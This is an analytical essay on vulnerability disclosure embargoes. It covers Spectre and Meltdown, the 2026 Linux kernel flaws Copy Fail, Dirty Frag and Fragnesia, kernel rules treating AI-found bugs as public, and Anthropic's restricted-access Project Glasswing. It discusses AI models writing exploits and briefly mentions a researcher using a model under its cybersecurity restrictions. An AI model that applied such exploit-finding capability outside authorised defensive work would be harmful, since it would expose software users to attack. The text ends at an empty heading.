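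According to Kroah-Hartman, Intel never told Oracle about the flaws, and it excluded Debian, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain. He said most of the world runs Debian or their own version of the kernel, so most Linux users had nobody preparing a fix for them. Intel was used to working with companies, and an embargo built on nondisclosure agreements between companies had no obvious place for volunteers.

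FreeBSD was briefed in late December, after signing a nondisclosure agreement. In *Response to Meltdown and Spectre*, FreeBSD's security officer, Tetlow (2018), told users on January 8, five days after the flaws became public, that the late notice had delayed the fixes. He hoped to finish writing the main Meltdown patch that week and test it the week after, with patches for older versions to follow. His team hadn't yet worked out which parts of the system one form of Spectre affected. The FreeBSD Foundation (2018) dates the first Meltdown patch, for the development version only, to mid-January. FreeBSD would have needed several weeks even with good notice, so it would probably have missed the planned disclosure date of January 9 as well.

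CERT/CC's exclusion did a different kind of damage, because its analysts had to write public advice about a flaw they had only just heard of. Their first version said the solution was to replace the processor, which was more or less true, but few people could do it. VentureBeat's *Only way to fix Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities is to replace CPU* (2018) reports that CERT/CC dropped the recommendation a day later and told people to install updates instead. Will Dormann, one of the analysts, told The Verge that they could have written a more accurate document with earlier notice.

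DigitalOcean published its first notice on January 3. In *A message about Intel security findings*, DigitalOcean said that Intel's "strict embargo" had kept the company from understanding how the flaw might affect it. Amazon, a much larger competitor, had told its cloud customers on December 14 to expect restarts on January 5. DigitalOcean restarted its first machines on February 5 and its last on April 17.

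The embargo explains only part of that difference. Spectre fixes were still scarce in mid-January, and DigitalOcean preferred testing one thorough update to installing several partial ones. This caution also helped it avoid Intel's first microcode, which made other Intel customers' machines unstable.

### Chinese companies and the US government

In late January 2018 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had told some large customers about the flaws before it told Washington. The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018) names Lenovo and Alibaba among them. At a Senate hearing on July 11, the committee's chairman, John Thune, said Huawei had also known. Only IBM reported contacting the US government before January 3, according to MeriTalk (2018), and no vendor had asked CERT/CC for help. Bill Nelson, the committee's senior Democrat, called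 the lack of notice "just baffling and also inexcusable."

The senators' main fear was that the Chinese government had learned of the flaws while American agencies were still exposed. Witnesses at the hearing thought the companies had probably passed the information on, according to Defense One's *China Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs Before the US*. Security researchers quoted in Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government* had seen no evidence that anyone misused the information. That is only mildly reassuring, because Kim testified that Arm had no way to detect whether an attacker had exploited the flaws.

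Leaving out the Chinese companies would also have had a downside. People all over the world use Lenovo's computers, and Alibaba runs a large cloud service of the kind most at risk. If the two companies had received no advance notice, their customers would have been in the same position as DigitalOcean's.

It is less clear what the US government would have done with earlier notice. It could have prepared its own agencies and given hospitals, power companies and others accurate advice on the first day, but it could not have written the microcode. Manion complained mainly that the disclosure took organizations by surprise. They spent considerable effort working out what had happened, and he thought this distracted them from security problems that may have been more urgent.

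### The first fixes went wrong

Several of the early updates caused problems. Some of Microsoft's Windows updates stopped certain AMD computers from starting, and some antivirus programs stopped working with the new Windows code. Microsoft's first Meltdown update for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 was worse than the flaw, because it mistakenly let any user read the kernel's memory and take complete control of the machine. Intel's microcode made some computers restart unexpectedly, and on January 22 Intel advised people to stop installing it, as the University of Michigan told its staff in *Apply updates for computer chip vulnerabilities* (2018).

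Many engineers were still testing on January 3 because they thought they had until the 9th, according to an interview in All About Circuits. With six more days, they would probably have caught some of these mistakes. But Intel didn't withdraw its microcode until thirteen days after the planned disclosure date, so the microcode fault would have reached customers anyway. Manion blames both the difficulty of the problem and the lack of time some of those involved had. I would also blame the separation of the Linux vendors, since programmers who can't compare their work are less likely to notice each other's errors.

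The fixes may not have been worth the trouble for many people. Manion advised users to weigh the side effects before installing the fixes, and thought individuals might gain little from them. He said operators of industrial control systems should not install them without significant testing.

### Intel's defense

Within weeks of the public disclosure, on January 24, 2018, leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*, the lawmakers asked whether the secrecy was appropriate given how many companies it had "caught off guard".

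The replies suggest that nobody was responsible for the list of insiders. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that the seven companies said Project Zero had set the embargo after consulting them. Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry* reports that Google let the vendors decide whether to tell governments or anyone else. Horn had asked each chip maker to warn the companies it thought needed to know. The three chip makers did this separately, so all of them could easily miss a project such as Debian.

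Intel (2018) made the fullest case for the secrecy in its letter to the committee. It said it had followed standard practice, citing the CERT guide and an international standard for disclosure. It said it knew of no attacks and had told only companies that could help protect users. It argued that telling more companies would have made a leak more likely without producing fixes any sooner. Intel also said that it had planned to brief governments before January 9 and that significant protections were in place when the news broke.

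Much of this is correct. Power companies and hospitals could not have helped write the fixes, and Intel had reason to think that industrial control computers, which rarely run outside code, were at low risk. But the claim that telling more organizations would not have sped up the fixes is wrong for Debian, Oracle and FreeBSD, which write or adapt their own kernels. Manion told the Senate that people generally agree on informing those who can remove or substantially reduce a flaw. By that standard, Intel's practice fell short of the guidance it cited.

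The plan to brief governments is hard to judge because Intel didn't say how far ahead of the disclosure it meant to do so. A briefing scheduled only a few days ahead would not have helped, because the disclosure came six days early. Manion pointed out that Microsoft has a program that notifies qualified governments of a disclosure, but it gives them only five days' notice.

Intel declined to send a witness to the July hearing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*, so the senators heard its case mostly from others. Manion, who was less critical than the senators, called the response "reasonably successful" because fierce competitors had cooperated and the large software and cloud companies had protected many users at once. He thought the companies had worried too much about leaks and could have included more vendors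 and warned more organizations without any new rules. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standard, told The Verge that the response was probably the best anyone could have managed.

### A wide circle or a narrow one

CERT/CC normally tells more people than the chip makers did, and it accepts that this makes leaks more likely. Manion said he knew of only a few leaks by organizations that CERT/CC had notified, in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. Few of those cases were probably as tempting to talk about as Spectre and Meltdown, so the record doesn't show that a larger group would have kept the secret for seven months.

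The risk of a leak depends on how long organizations must keep the secret as well as on how many of them know it. Suppose that each organization has one chance in a thousand of leaking in any given week, independently of the others. If twenty organizations learn of a flaw 31 weeks before publication, they will all keep the secret about 54 percent of the time. If another thirty learn of it at the start, the figure falls to 21 percent. If those thirty instead learn of it two weeks before publication, the figure falls only to 51 percent. Real leaks are probably more common toward the end, when more engineers are installing fixes and more reporters are asking questions, so late additions add somewhat more risk than this, but still much less than early ones.

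Two weeks' notice would have been enough for CERT/CC to write sensible advice and for DigitalOcean to plan its restarts, but it was not enough for FreeBSD, which had to write a fix. Manion would follow the same logic, telling the chip makers first, then the developers of operating systems and virtualization software, and then, in rare cases, the large cloud companies and the people who protect critical infrastructure. Under that order, Debian, Oracle and FreeBSD would have heard at about the same time as Microsoft.

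Early warnings also raise a question of fairness, because they are worth money to a cloud company whose competitors don't get them, and the companies best placed to help with a fix tend to be the biggest. Anthropic faced a similar choice when it picked its early partners for Project Glasswing.

### Later chip embargoes

FIRST had published guidelines for cases with many vendors in June 2017, the month of Horn's reports, and it revised them in 2020. Thune told reporters that he preferred a change in the industry's habits to a new law, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures*.

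The companies did change some of them. Researchers soon found more flaws in the same family. Before one of these, Variant 4, became public in May 2018, Arm told the US government about it and gave the affected users of its finished designs about a month's notice. Thune said several companies had told the government more than a month ahead.

Foreshadow, which became public on August 14, 2018, went better for Linux. Kroah-Hartman, who had earlier accused Intel of ruining his Christmas, said that Intel had notified the kernel developers properly and let them work on the fixes together. He also described a new private channel through which Windows and Linux developers helped fix each other's bugs.

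In 2019 the Linux developers described the new arrangement in *Embargoed hardware issues*, part of the kernel's documentation. A chip maker now contacts a small hardware security team, which chooses the developers needed for the fix and connects them through an encrypted mailing list. The team can't sign nondisclosure agreements because it is not a formal body, so it offers a memorandum of understanding instead. The arrangement deals with both of Kroah-Hartman's complaints, because the developers can talk to one another and don't have to work for a company that has a contract with Intel. Linux patches still have to appear in public eventually.

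Smaller cloud companies seem to have done somewhat better too. Intel disclosed another group of flaws, Microarchitectural Data Sampling, on May 14, 2019. DigitalOcean's *May 2019 Intel vulnerability* (2019) reports that the company installed the new microcode on its whole platform the same week it arrived. The comparison with 2018 is rough because the fixes were different. Better notice also doesn't guarantee that a fix will be ready on the day of disclosure. DigitalOcean's *An update about Intel's recent CVE announcement* describes a later case in which the company was able to test a trial version of the microcode but was still waiting for the finished version weeks after Intel had announced the flaws.

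### Laws that bring governments in

In 2018 companies could still choose whether to tell a government about a flaw. Manion listed several reasons they hesitated: governments are regulators as well as customers, telling one government may seem unfair to others, and a company needs some confidence that a government will use the information only for defense. He also doubted that anyone could keep a particular government out of a large embargo, since "the internet doesn't stop at national borders" and nobody can control what a foreign company tells its own authorities.

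China has since made such reports compulsory. Under rules that took effect on September 1, 2021, a company that provides hardware or software in China must report a flaw in its products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, whether or not a fix exists. The report must include technical details. The ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and the national emergency response center. The rules also forbid giving unpublished details to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's provider. The rules encourage outside researchers to report to the ministry but don't require it.

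Had these rules existed in 2017, Lenovo, Alibaba and Huawei would apparently have had to report Spectre and Meltdown within two days of Intel's warning, whatever they had promised Intel. In December 2021 the ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library. An Alibaba engineer had reported the flaw to the library's maintainers.

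The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is narrower. Since September 11, 2026, it has required manufacturers to report a flaw in their products once they know attackers are exploiting it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller information within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts in other member states, but it can delay this on security grounds, for example while a coordinated disclosure is under way.

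Spectre and Meltdown would not have triggered the European reporting duty, because nobody knew of any attacks that used them. European authorities now learn of a flaw under active attack within a day, while Project Zero and Anthropic still give the vendor seven days before they publish such a flaw.

A vendor could try to avoid the Chinese rules by leaving Chinese companies out of an embargo, but that would leave those companies' customers unprotected, and a vendor that itself sells in China may have to report anyway. Telling no government is therefore no longer neutral. If a chip maker repeated Intel's 2017 choices today, the Chinese government would be entitled to a report within two days, while the US government would still have to wait until the chip maker decided to inform it.

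## The Linux kernel embargoes of spring 2026

The private channel that Linux developers built after Spectre and Meltdown handles only hardware flaws. Other kernel flaws go through an older process, in which the fix is usually public before the maintainers of Linux distributions (the packaged versions most people install, such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat's) learn why it matters. Over two weeks in April and May 2026, researchers published three serious kernel flaws, Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia, each of which let a user with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take complete control of it. Distribution maintainers got four hours' private warning of Dirty Frag and apparently none of the other two.

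### How Linux handles a secret flaw

Someone who finds a kernel flaw reports it to the maintainers of the affected code and to the kernel security team, which has a private mailing list and concentrates on getting the bug fixed. Other developers have to review the patch, so it normally goes to a public mailing list and then into the public code. Its description explains the programming mistake but not what an attacker could do with it. Kernel developers have long worked this way. Torvalds (2008) wrote in *[stable] Linux 2.6.25.10* that he disliked embargoes, didn't think they worked, and wanted to fix things as soon as possible.

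Linux distributions receive warnings through linux-distros, a separate members-only mailing list hosted by the security project Openwall. The Linux kernel documentation page *Security bugs* says that coordinating the two groups is difficult because their rules differ. The kernel team counts its occasional embargoes from the day a fix is available. On linux-distros, an embargo starts the day a report arrives and lasts at most 14 days, after which the details go to a public list, oss-security.

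The distributions list also tells people who find kernel flaws to wait for the fix before writing to the list. By then the fix is usually public, so the embargo keeps only the explanation of the flaw secret. The list's founder, known as Solar Designer, says the list normally avoids embargoing flaws that already have public fixes, but makes an exception to suit the kernel team (Solar Designer (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*).

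Some finders have tired of dealing with both groups. In March 2026 the security firm Qualys announced that it would coordinate disclosure of future kernel flaws with the kernel team alone, because the two groups' rules had become too hard to reconcile. It also said that the distributions had thoroughly reviewed and tested its patches and had prepared their updates in advance.

### Copy Fail: a fix without a warning

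The security firm Theori found the Copy Fail bug with the help of its own AI tool and reported it to the kernel developers, who fixed it in the main code and the newest stable kernels. On April 29, Theori published the details and a working exploit on a dedicated website without first telling the distributions. According to Greg Kroah-Hartman, Theori had also not told the kernel security team that the website and exploit were coming.

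Red Hat, Ubuntu, Amazon and SUSE had published advisories but no updated kernels, although the website said that most major distributions were already shipping the fix. Debian's volunteers released an updated kernel the next day, about nine hours after the kernel developers had tagged a fixed version of the older kernel that Debian uses. Red Hat did not release its first fix until May 4. Within days of that, The Hacker News (2026) reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

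Kroah-Hartman thought the distributions could have noticed sooner. The kernel team had given Copy Fail a severity score, which it rarely does, and he wondered why people had ignored it. Solar Designer checked and found that the team had scored 168 flaws on Saturday, April 25, all between 7.1 and 9.8 out of 10. Copy Fail got 7.8, so a distribution that treated its score as a warning would have had to treat the other 167 the same way. Nothing in the explanation of the score marked the flaw as urgent, and two of the four days before publication fell on a weekend.

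Theori's chief executive reportedly defended the company by saying that the old way of coordinating doesn't scale now that AI finds so many flaws. That worry is reasonable when there are hundreds of reports, but it is a poor excuse for this one, since Theori had time to build a website and could have emailed the distributions. Solar Designer doesn't put all the blame on researchers, though, because both groups' instructions discourage researchers from warning the distributions and make it difficult to do so.

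### Dirty Frag: an embargo of four hours

The researcher Hyunwoo Kim did follow the instructions. Dirty Frag combines two flaws in the kernel's networking code, one in ESP, which encrypts traffic for some virtual private networks, and one in RxRPC, which a network file system uses. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat (2026) reconstructed the sequence of events from Kim's write-up and the public mailing lists. The times in the table come from Openwall (2026).

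| Date (UTC) | In public | In private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 29 | Kim posts a patch for the RxRPC flaw | He reports the flaw and an exploit to the kernel security team |
| April 30 | Kim posts a patch for the ESP flaw | He reports that flaw too. Nine hours later Kuan-Ting Chen independently reports the same one |
| May 4 | Chen posts a different ESP patch, the one that developers eventually adopt | |
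| May 7 | Developers merge Chen's patch into the networking code | At 15:01 Kim tells the distributions, with publication planned for May 12 |
| May 7 | An outsider publishes an exploit for the ESP flaw. At 18:59 Kim's announcement reaches oss-security | |

Press accounts did not make clear how the embargoed information got out. The Record wrote that nobody knew who the outsider was. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) referred to a "third-party leak", which suggests that someone on the distributions list had disclosed it.

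The primary posts give a different account. On the evening of May 7, a researcher called SiCk explained on oss-security that he had built his exploit from Chen's patch (SiCk (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*). Another researcher, Brad Spengler, had publicly remarked that the patch fixed a flaw of the same class as Copy Fail. SiCk read the patch, recognized the flaw, and published. He said he had not been in contact with anyone under the embargo, had never seen Kim's write-up, and had not known about the May 12 date. Gentoo developer James (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, accepted this account, thanked him for the correction, and thought the episode showed how quickly people now get from a fix to an exploit.

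The outsider was probably SiCk. He apologized to Kim for undermining his work, and Kim described an unrelated third party who had published independently. SiCk's account covered only "at least one" of the exploits in circulation, and he did not say what time he published his own, so someone else may have published slightly earlier. There is no sign that anyone on the list leaked. A smaller list or stricter rules for its members would not have prevented what happened, because anyone could read the patch.

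Laovakul and Pawanawiwat conclude that the embargo protected only Kim's exploit code, not the secret. That seems right, and it fits Project Zero's later decision to stop allowing time for installation after a patch. The order of events also hurt the distributions, because outsiders could read Kim's patches for a week before the distributions heard what they were for. If the rules had let Kim write to the distributions when he posted the patches, the distributions would have had that week to prepare, though Chen's better patch existed only for the last three days of it.

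Kim had agreed with the distributions that if a third party broke the embargo by publishing the exploit, he would publish everything, so that defenders would have one reliable account instead of fragments. He checked with them again on May 7 before publishing. The drawback was that the third party had released an exploit only for the ESP flaw, while Kim's publication also covered the RxRPC flaw. The next day, Kroah-Hartman reported in *Dirty Frag* (Greg KH, 2026) that the latest stable kernels fixed the ESP flaw but that no released kernel fixed the RxRPC one. Kim's RxRPC patch had been public since April 29, so a capable attacker could perhaps have found that flaw anyway, but his publication gave less capable attackers working code.

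AlmaLinux released updated kernels on the first day, but most large distributions did not. Their users could protect themselves by switching off the affected networking features, unless they needed those features for a private network. Administrators who had applied a similar workaround for Copy Fail were still exposed, because that workaround disabled a different part of the kernel.

### Fragnesia: no notice at all

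On May 13 the firm V12 Security published the Fragnesia flaw with an exploit and sent a patch to the public networking list the same day. Kim analyzed the flaw within hours, in a message that Solar Designer passed on (Solar Designer (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*). He said the fix for Dirty Frag had accidentally introduced the flaw, which was therefore only about nine days old. V12's patch also missed other routes to the same flaw, so he advised people to keep using the Dirty Frag workaround.

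Schaumann (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, pointed out that V12 described the affected versions differently. V12 wrote on its page that every version with Dirty Frag was vulnerable, which would include kernels from long before the fix. An administrator reading both accounts could not tell whether a machine without the Dirty Frag fix was also exposed to Fragnesia.

Schaumann also objected to how V12 had put the code online. As far as he could tell, it had not told the kernel developers or the distributions beforehand. He accepted that embargoes are losing much of their value, but he found it unacceptable for researchers to publish this way to promote an AI service for finding flaws.

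A day's private notice would have given Kim time to find the gaps in the patch before the exploit was public, even though V12 could have argued that secrecy was hopeless with so many kernel security researchers looking at that code that week.

More variants followed quickly. Kim posted two on the day Fragnesia came out. Sultan Alsawaf, of the Linux company CIQ, posted another on May 14. He had found it and generated an exploit with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He said he had done this with his "hands tied" because his company didn't yet have an exemption from the model's cybersecurity restrictions. V12 published a fourth variant on May 15. In *Linux kernel*, Solar Designer (2026) suspected that V12 had worked from Alsawaf's public post instead of finding the flaw independently. He asked V12 about it and got no reply.

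By May 21 developers had merged a patch for all four. Kim expected more variants as long as the kernel kept processing data in place to save time.

### Whom should the kernel team warn?

Kroah-Hartman thinks the kernel team should warn nobody early. So much of the world runs on Linux that any list leaves out people with a good claim to be on it, and he sees no way to explain to a government why a few distributions should hear first. He also believes every early-warning list leaks, because he thinks governments would not otherwise allow such lists to exist. He says Copy Fail looked like any other bug the team fixes in a normal week until somebody made a website for it. He advises users to run the newest kernel.

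Many organizations can't easily do that. Red Hat builds its products on an older kernel and adapts individual fixes to it, to spare customers disruptive updates. Debian does much the same, but without a paid staff like Red Hat's. A member of Debian's security team said they would have liked a warning about Copy Fail, and perhaps some help adapting the fix, but learned of the flaw when everyone else did.

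The dispute is partly about whether a distribution is a user of the kernel or one of the parties that fix it. Kroah-Hartman himself had complained when Intel left Debian out of the Spectre and Meltdown embargo. Art Manion's test is whether a party can remove or substantially reduce the flaw. Under that test, distributions that adapt patches to older kernels qualify for a warning, but a company that only installs the patched kernels does not. Limiting the list to those distributions would avoid having to include every kernel user, though it would still leave out some deserving projects.

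Solar Designer proposed that the kernel team give the distributions about a week's notice, and never more than 14 days, of the few flaws it knows will attract attention. That would help only when the team knows in advance. He assumed it had known that Copy Fail would attract attention, but Kroah-Hartman says nobody had mentioned the planned announcement. When the team doesn't know, the finder has to warn the distributions.

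### Do short embargoes still hold?

Kroah-Hartman's claim about leaks is hard to test, but Openwall publishes how long each embargo on the distributions list lasted. The 2025 figures come from Openwall, and the 2017 figures come from Fiskerstrand's *(linux-)distros list use statistics*.

| Period | Reports | Reports per month | Average embargo | Median embargo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June–October 2017 | 24 | 4.8 | 6.95 days | Not given |
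| 2025 | 79 | 6.6 | 6.95 days | 6.99 days |
| January–October 2026 | 139 | 13.9 | 8.62 days | 6.73 days |

The number of reports per month doubled in 2026, and the number of flaws rose even more because some reports covered many. One from the file-copying tool rsync covered 33 in August, and one from curl covered 24 in October. The median embargo hardly changed, and it is a better guide than the average. The average rose because seven reports took between 26 and 58 days to reach oss-security, far beyond the 14-day limit. The slowest was published under the heading "AI slop", and two of the seven had already appeared elsewhere within eleven days.

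Kernel embargoes changed much more. The three kernel reports that reached the list between January and April stayed private for 14, 20 and 50 days. In May, the embargo on Dirty Frag lasted four hours. A week later, another kernel flaw became public less than three and a half hours after the distributions heard of it, although its finder had planned to publish it on May 20. From June to October, the list handled ten more kernel reports, with embargoes of two to seven days (median five). None was posted to oss-security more than a few hours early, and two came out late.

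Ten cases is a small sample, and it leaves out finders who distrust the list. The figures also wouldn't show a quiet leak to a government, so Kroah-Hartman could still be right. They do suggest that short kernel embargoes were still possible after the failures in May. Qualys seems to have thought so too, because in July it brought another kernel flaw to the distributions list, four months after saying it would stop doing so.

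### Treating AI-found flaws as public

Meanwhile, kernel developers were discussing whether many of these flaws should be secret at all. On May 3 Willy Tarreau, who helps handle reports to the security team, proposed new instructions to keep ordinary bugs off the team's private list, which people using automated tools were filling up. Linus Torvalds went further in his May 6 reply, saying that any security bug found with AI should count as public (quoted in Tarreau, 2026, *Documentation*).

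Torvalds reasoned that a private list is useful only for bugs that other people don't know about. If one person can find a bug with more or less standard AI tools, others can too, so it isn't secret. Keeping it private then protects nobody and makes it harder to deal with. He exempted bugs that take special hardware or a government's resources to find. He also admitted that the state of his inbox might have influenced him.

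Tarreau mostly agreed. He said duplicates had risen sharply in the preceding weeks, with up to three reports of the same issue within two days. But he had used such tools himself and knew the results depend a lot on how a person uses them and even more on luck, so two people with the same model won't necessarily find the same bug. He wanted to allow for finders who had good reason to think nobody else had repeated their work, but he couldn't think how to word this. Most reporters already believed they had done something exceptional, and the duplicates showed they were wrong.

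The wording that Tarreau settled on, and that Kroah-Hartman approved on May 9, is now in the Linux kernel documentation and contains no such exception. Anyone who used AI assistance to identify a bug "must treat it as public", even with valid reasons to think otherwise, because such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". The finder should mention that code to trigger the bug exists but not publish it, and maintainers can then ask for it privately. The documentation had already allowed public reports of flaws that anyone could find with a widely available scanner, and the new rule puts AI models in the same category as those scanners.

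For the popular parts of the kernel, the evidence supports it. If three researchers report a bug within two days, an attacker with a similar model could easily have found it too. But the team has not said what share of AI-found bugs are reported more than once, and "up to three" describes the worst case. Some of the overlap comes from researchers following the same news. Kim and Chen reported the ESP flaw nine hours apart, the day after Copy Fail had drawn attention to that kind of mistake. A bug in a neglected driver may stay secret for much longer, and under the rule, its finder would announce it before anyone had written a fix. Withholding the trigger code offers limited protection, because Madhavapeddy's AI agents needed so little to work out an exploit.

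"AI assistance" is also a broad term. It covers both someone who lets a model scan the kernel overnight and an expert who spends weeks on a problem and asks a model to check one step. Few researchers now work without such tools, so the rule, taken literally, would soon leave the private list with little to do. The rule also gives finders who want an embargo a reason not to say how they found the bug.

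Developers on other projects were having similar thoughts. On April 28, the day before Copy Fail came out, Jeremy Stanley, who works on security for the cloud software OpenStack, wrote in the oss-security thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that he was sorely tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaws reported with a model's help, and to give up on embargoes for them. On May 20, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle replied that the kernel developers and the makers of three widely used DNS servers seemed to agree.

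OpenStack has kept its embargoes so far. Its six reports to the distributions list in October stayed private for 7 to 14 days. Stanley had also worried that AI companies train their models on what users type, so a maintainer who asks a model for help with a secret flaw might make it easier for the next user to find. He therefore thought developers should write patches for embargoed flaws without those models. Maintainers who followed that advice would lose the help that Anthropic cites as a reason for its shorter deadlines.

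## Project Glasswing: early access for defenders before general release

AI developers had borrowed ideas about disclosure from computer security well before 2026. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. OpenAI called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It then released larger versions in stages and shared the largest early with selected partners. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped the delay would give people time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and get used to such models. It knew that other researchers could build their own version. OpenAI published the full model after nine months,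 having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and by then others had released larger ones. The delay gave people time to think, but there was no software flaw for them to patch.

Once OpenAI had published GPT-2's parameters, it could no longer control who used them. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described an alternative in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets approved people use it remotely, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens only some of the rooms in a building. He thought that publishing only part of the information about a technology with good and bad uses rarely works, because people learn either too little to use it or enough to misuse it. He also suggested that governments or other outside bodies could decide who gets access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing combined a delayed release, like GPT-2's, with this kind of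 controlled access, and its early users had software vulnerabilities to patch.

### The model and the partners

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for security work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes its skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning. The paper describes a test in which models tried to write exploits for flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The test left out some of the browser's defenses. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and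 found a working one the next morning.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

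Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which participants could spend only on Mythos Preview. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to the security projects Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

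In return, partners were to use the model for defense. They could scan their own software and open-source code for flaws, examine compiled programs without their source code, and test their systems with simulated attacks. They accessed the model through Anthropic's service or the Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud platforms. Partners agreed to share what they learned with one another where they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published a first update after 45 days.

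Anthropic had wanted to enlarge the group sooner, but around the end of April the White House opposed its plan to add about 70 companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials cited security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic denied the shortage in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), and said it was discussing additional participants with the government.

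On June 2, after working with the US government and others, Anthropic announced a bigger expansion, to about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes many of them as suppliers of power, water, health care, communications or hardware, which the first group had barely covered. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

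### An embargo on a model

Glasswing has a counterpart for each part of an ordinary embargo, but some of the counterparts work quite differently.

| | Embargo on one flaw | Project Glasswing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What insiders keep from others | The details of the flaw, and often its existence | Use of the model, whose existence and abilities were public |
| Who is inside | Those who can fix the flaw, and sometimes a coordinator | About 50 organizations at first, about 200 after June 2 |
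| Who chooses them | The finder, the vendors or a coordinator | Anthropic, in consultation with the US government |
| What ends it | A fix, an agreed date or a leak | Anthropic's judgment that its safeguards are strong enough |
| What counts as a leak | An outsider learns or works out the details | An outsider uses the model or copies its parameters |

Intel and its partners tried to keep outsiders from noticing anything in 2017, whereas Anthropic announced that a model could find serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic could hardly have urged the whole industry to prepare without disclosing this. But attackers and rival developers also learned from the announcement that such a model was possible, though not which lines of code to look at.

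Each flaw that a partner finds also needs its own embargo. A company that uses Mythos Preview to find a flaw in shared open-source code still has to report it privately and wait for the maintainers to fix it. These embargoes run on their own schedules, so a flaw can still be secret and unfixed when Mythos Preview's developer gives more people access to the model.

Glasswing had no end date. Under Project Zero's rules, a vendor knows from the day a flaw is reported when the details will be published, and can plan around that date. Glasswing's partners had only Anthropic's June 2 forecast that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A set date would have helped them decide what to fix first, but it would also have committed Anthropic to releasing the model even if its safeguards weren't ready. Everyone else would have borne most of the risk of such a release,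 whereas the vendor is the one embarrassed when Project Zero publishes a flaw it failed to fix in time.

Leaks also differ in how much a developer can do about them. A developer can shut an intruder out of a hosted model, but nobody can recall stolen parameters or the published details of a flaw. In 2022, Stability AI planned a staged release for its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted version before the parameters. The parameters leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

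### Committing to findings without revealing them

Anthropic's announcement of thousands of serious flaws was hard to check because maintainers had patched fewer than 1 percent of the possible flaws the model had found, and describing the unpatched ones would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues therefore published 15 cryptographic hashes, each computed from a report or an exploit that Anthropic already had.

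A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice recover the file from the string or construct another file that matches it.

Suppose Anthropic has a report on a flaw in a cryptography library. It publishes a hash of the report on April 7 and sends the report itself to the maintainers. Once the disclosure period is over, it publishes the report, and anyone can compute the hash and compare it with the one from April. If they match, Anthropic had exactly that text in April, so it cannot have made up the finding later or rewritten the report after the maintainers pointed out a mistake.

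Until Anthropic publishes a file, outsiders can't tell from its hash what it contains. Carlini and colleagues note that the files could be empty. Even after publication, outsiders have to read the report and look at the maintainers' fix to tell whether the flaw was real. The team promised to reveal each of the 15 files within 135 days of reporting the flaw, which allowed 90 days for a fix and 45 for users to install it.

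Anthropic has since built a public ledger of hashes, which had 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026. At first, an entry shows only the hash and a date. After Anthropic reports the flaw, the entry also shows its severity and when the model found it. The project and the type of flaw are added when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays in the ledger with a label, so outsiders can count the withdrawals.

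The dates are less reliable than the hashes, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and says they can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. Anyone who wants independent proof of when Anthropic had a report needs a copy of the ledger saved at the time.

### How the window closed

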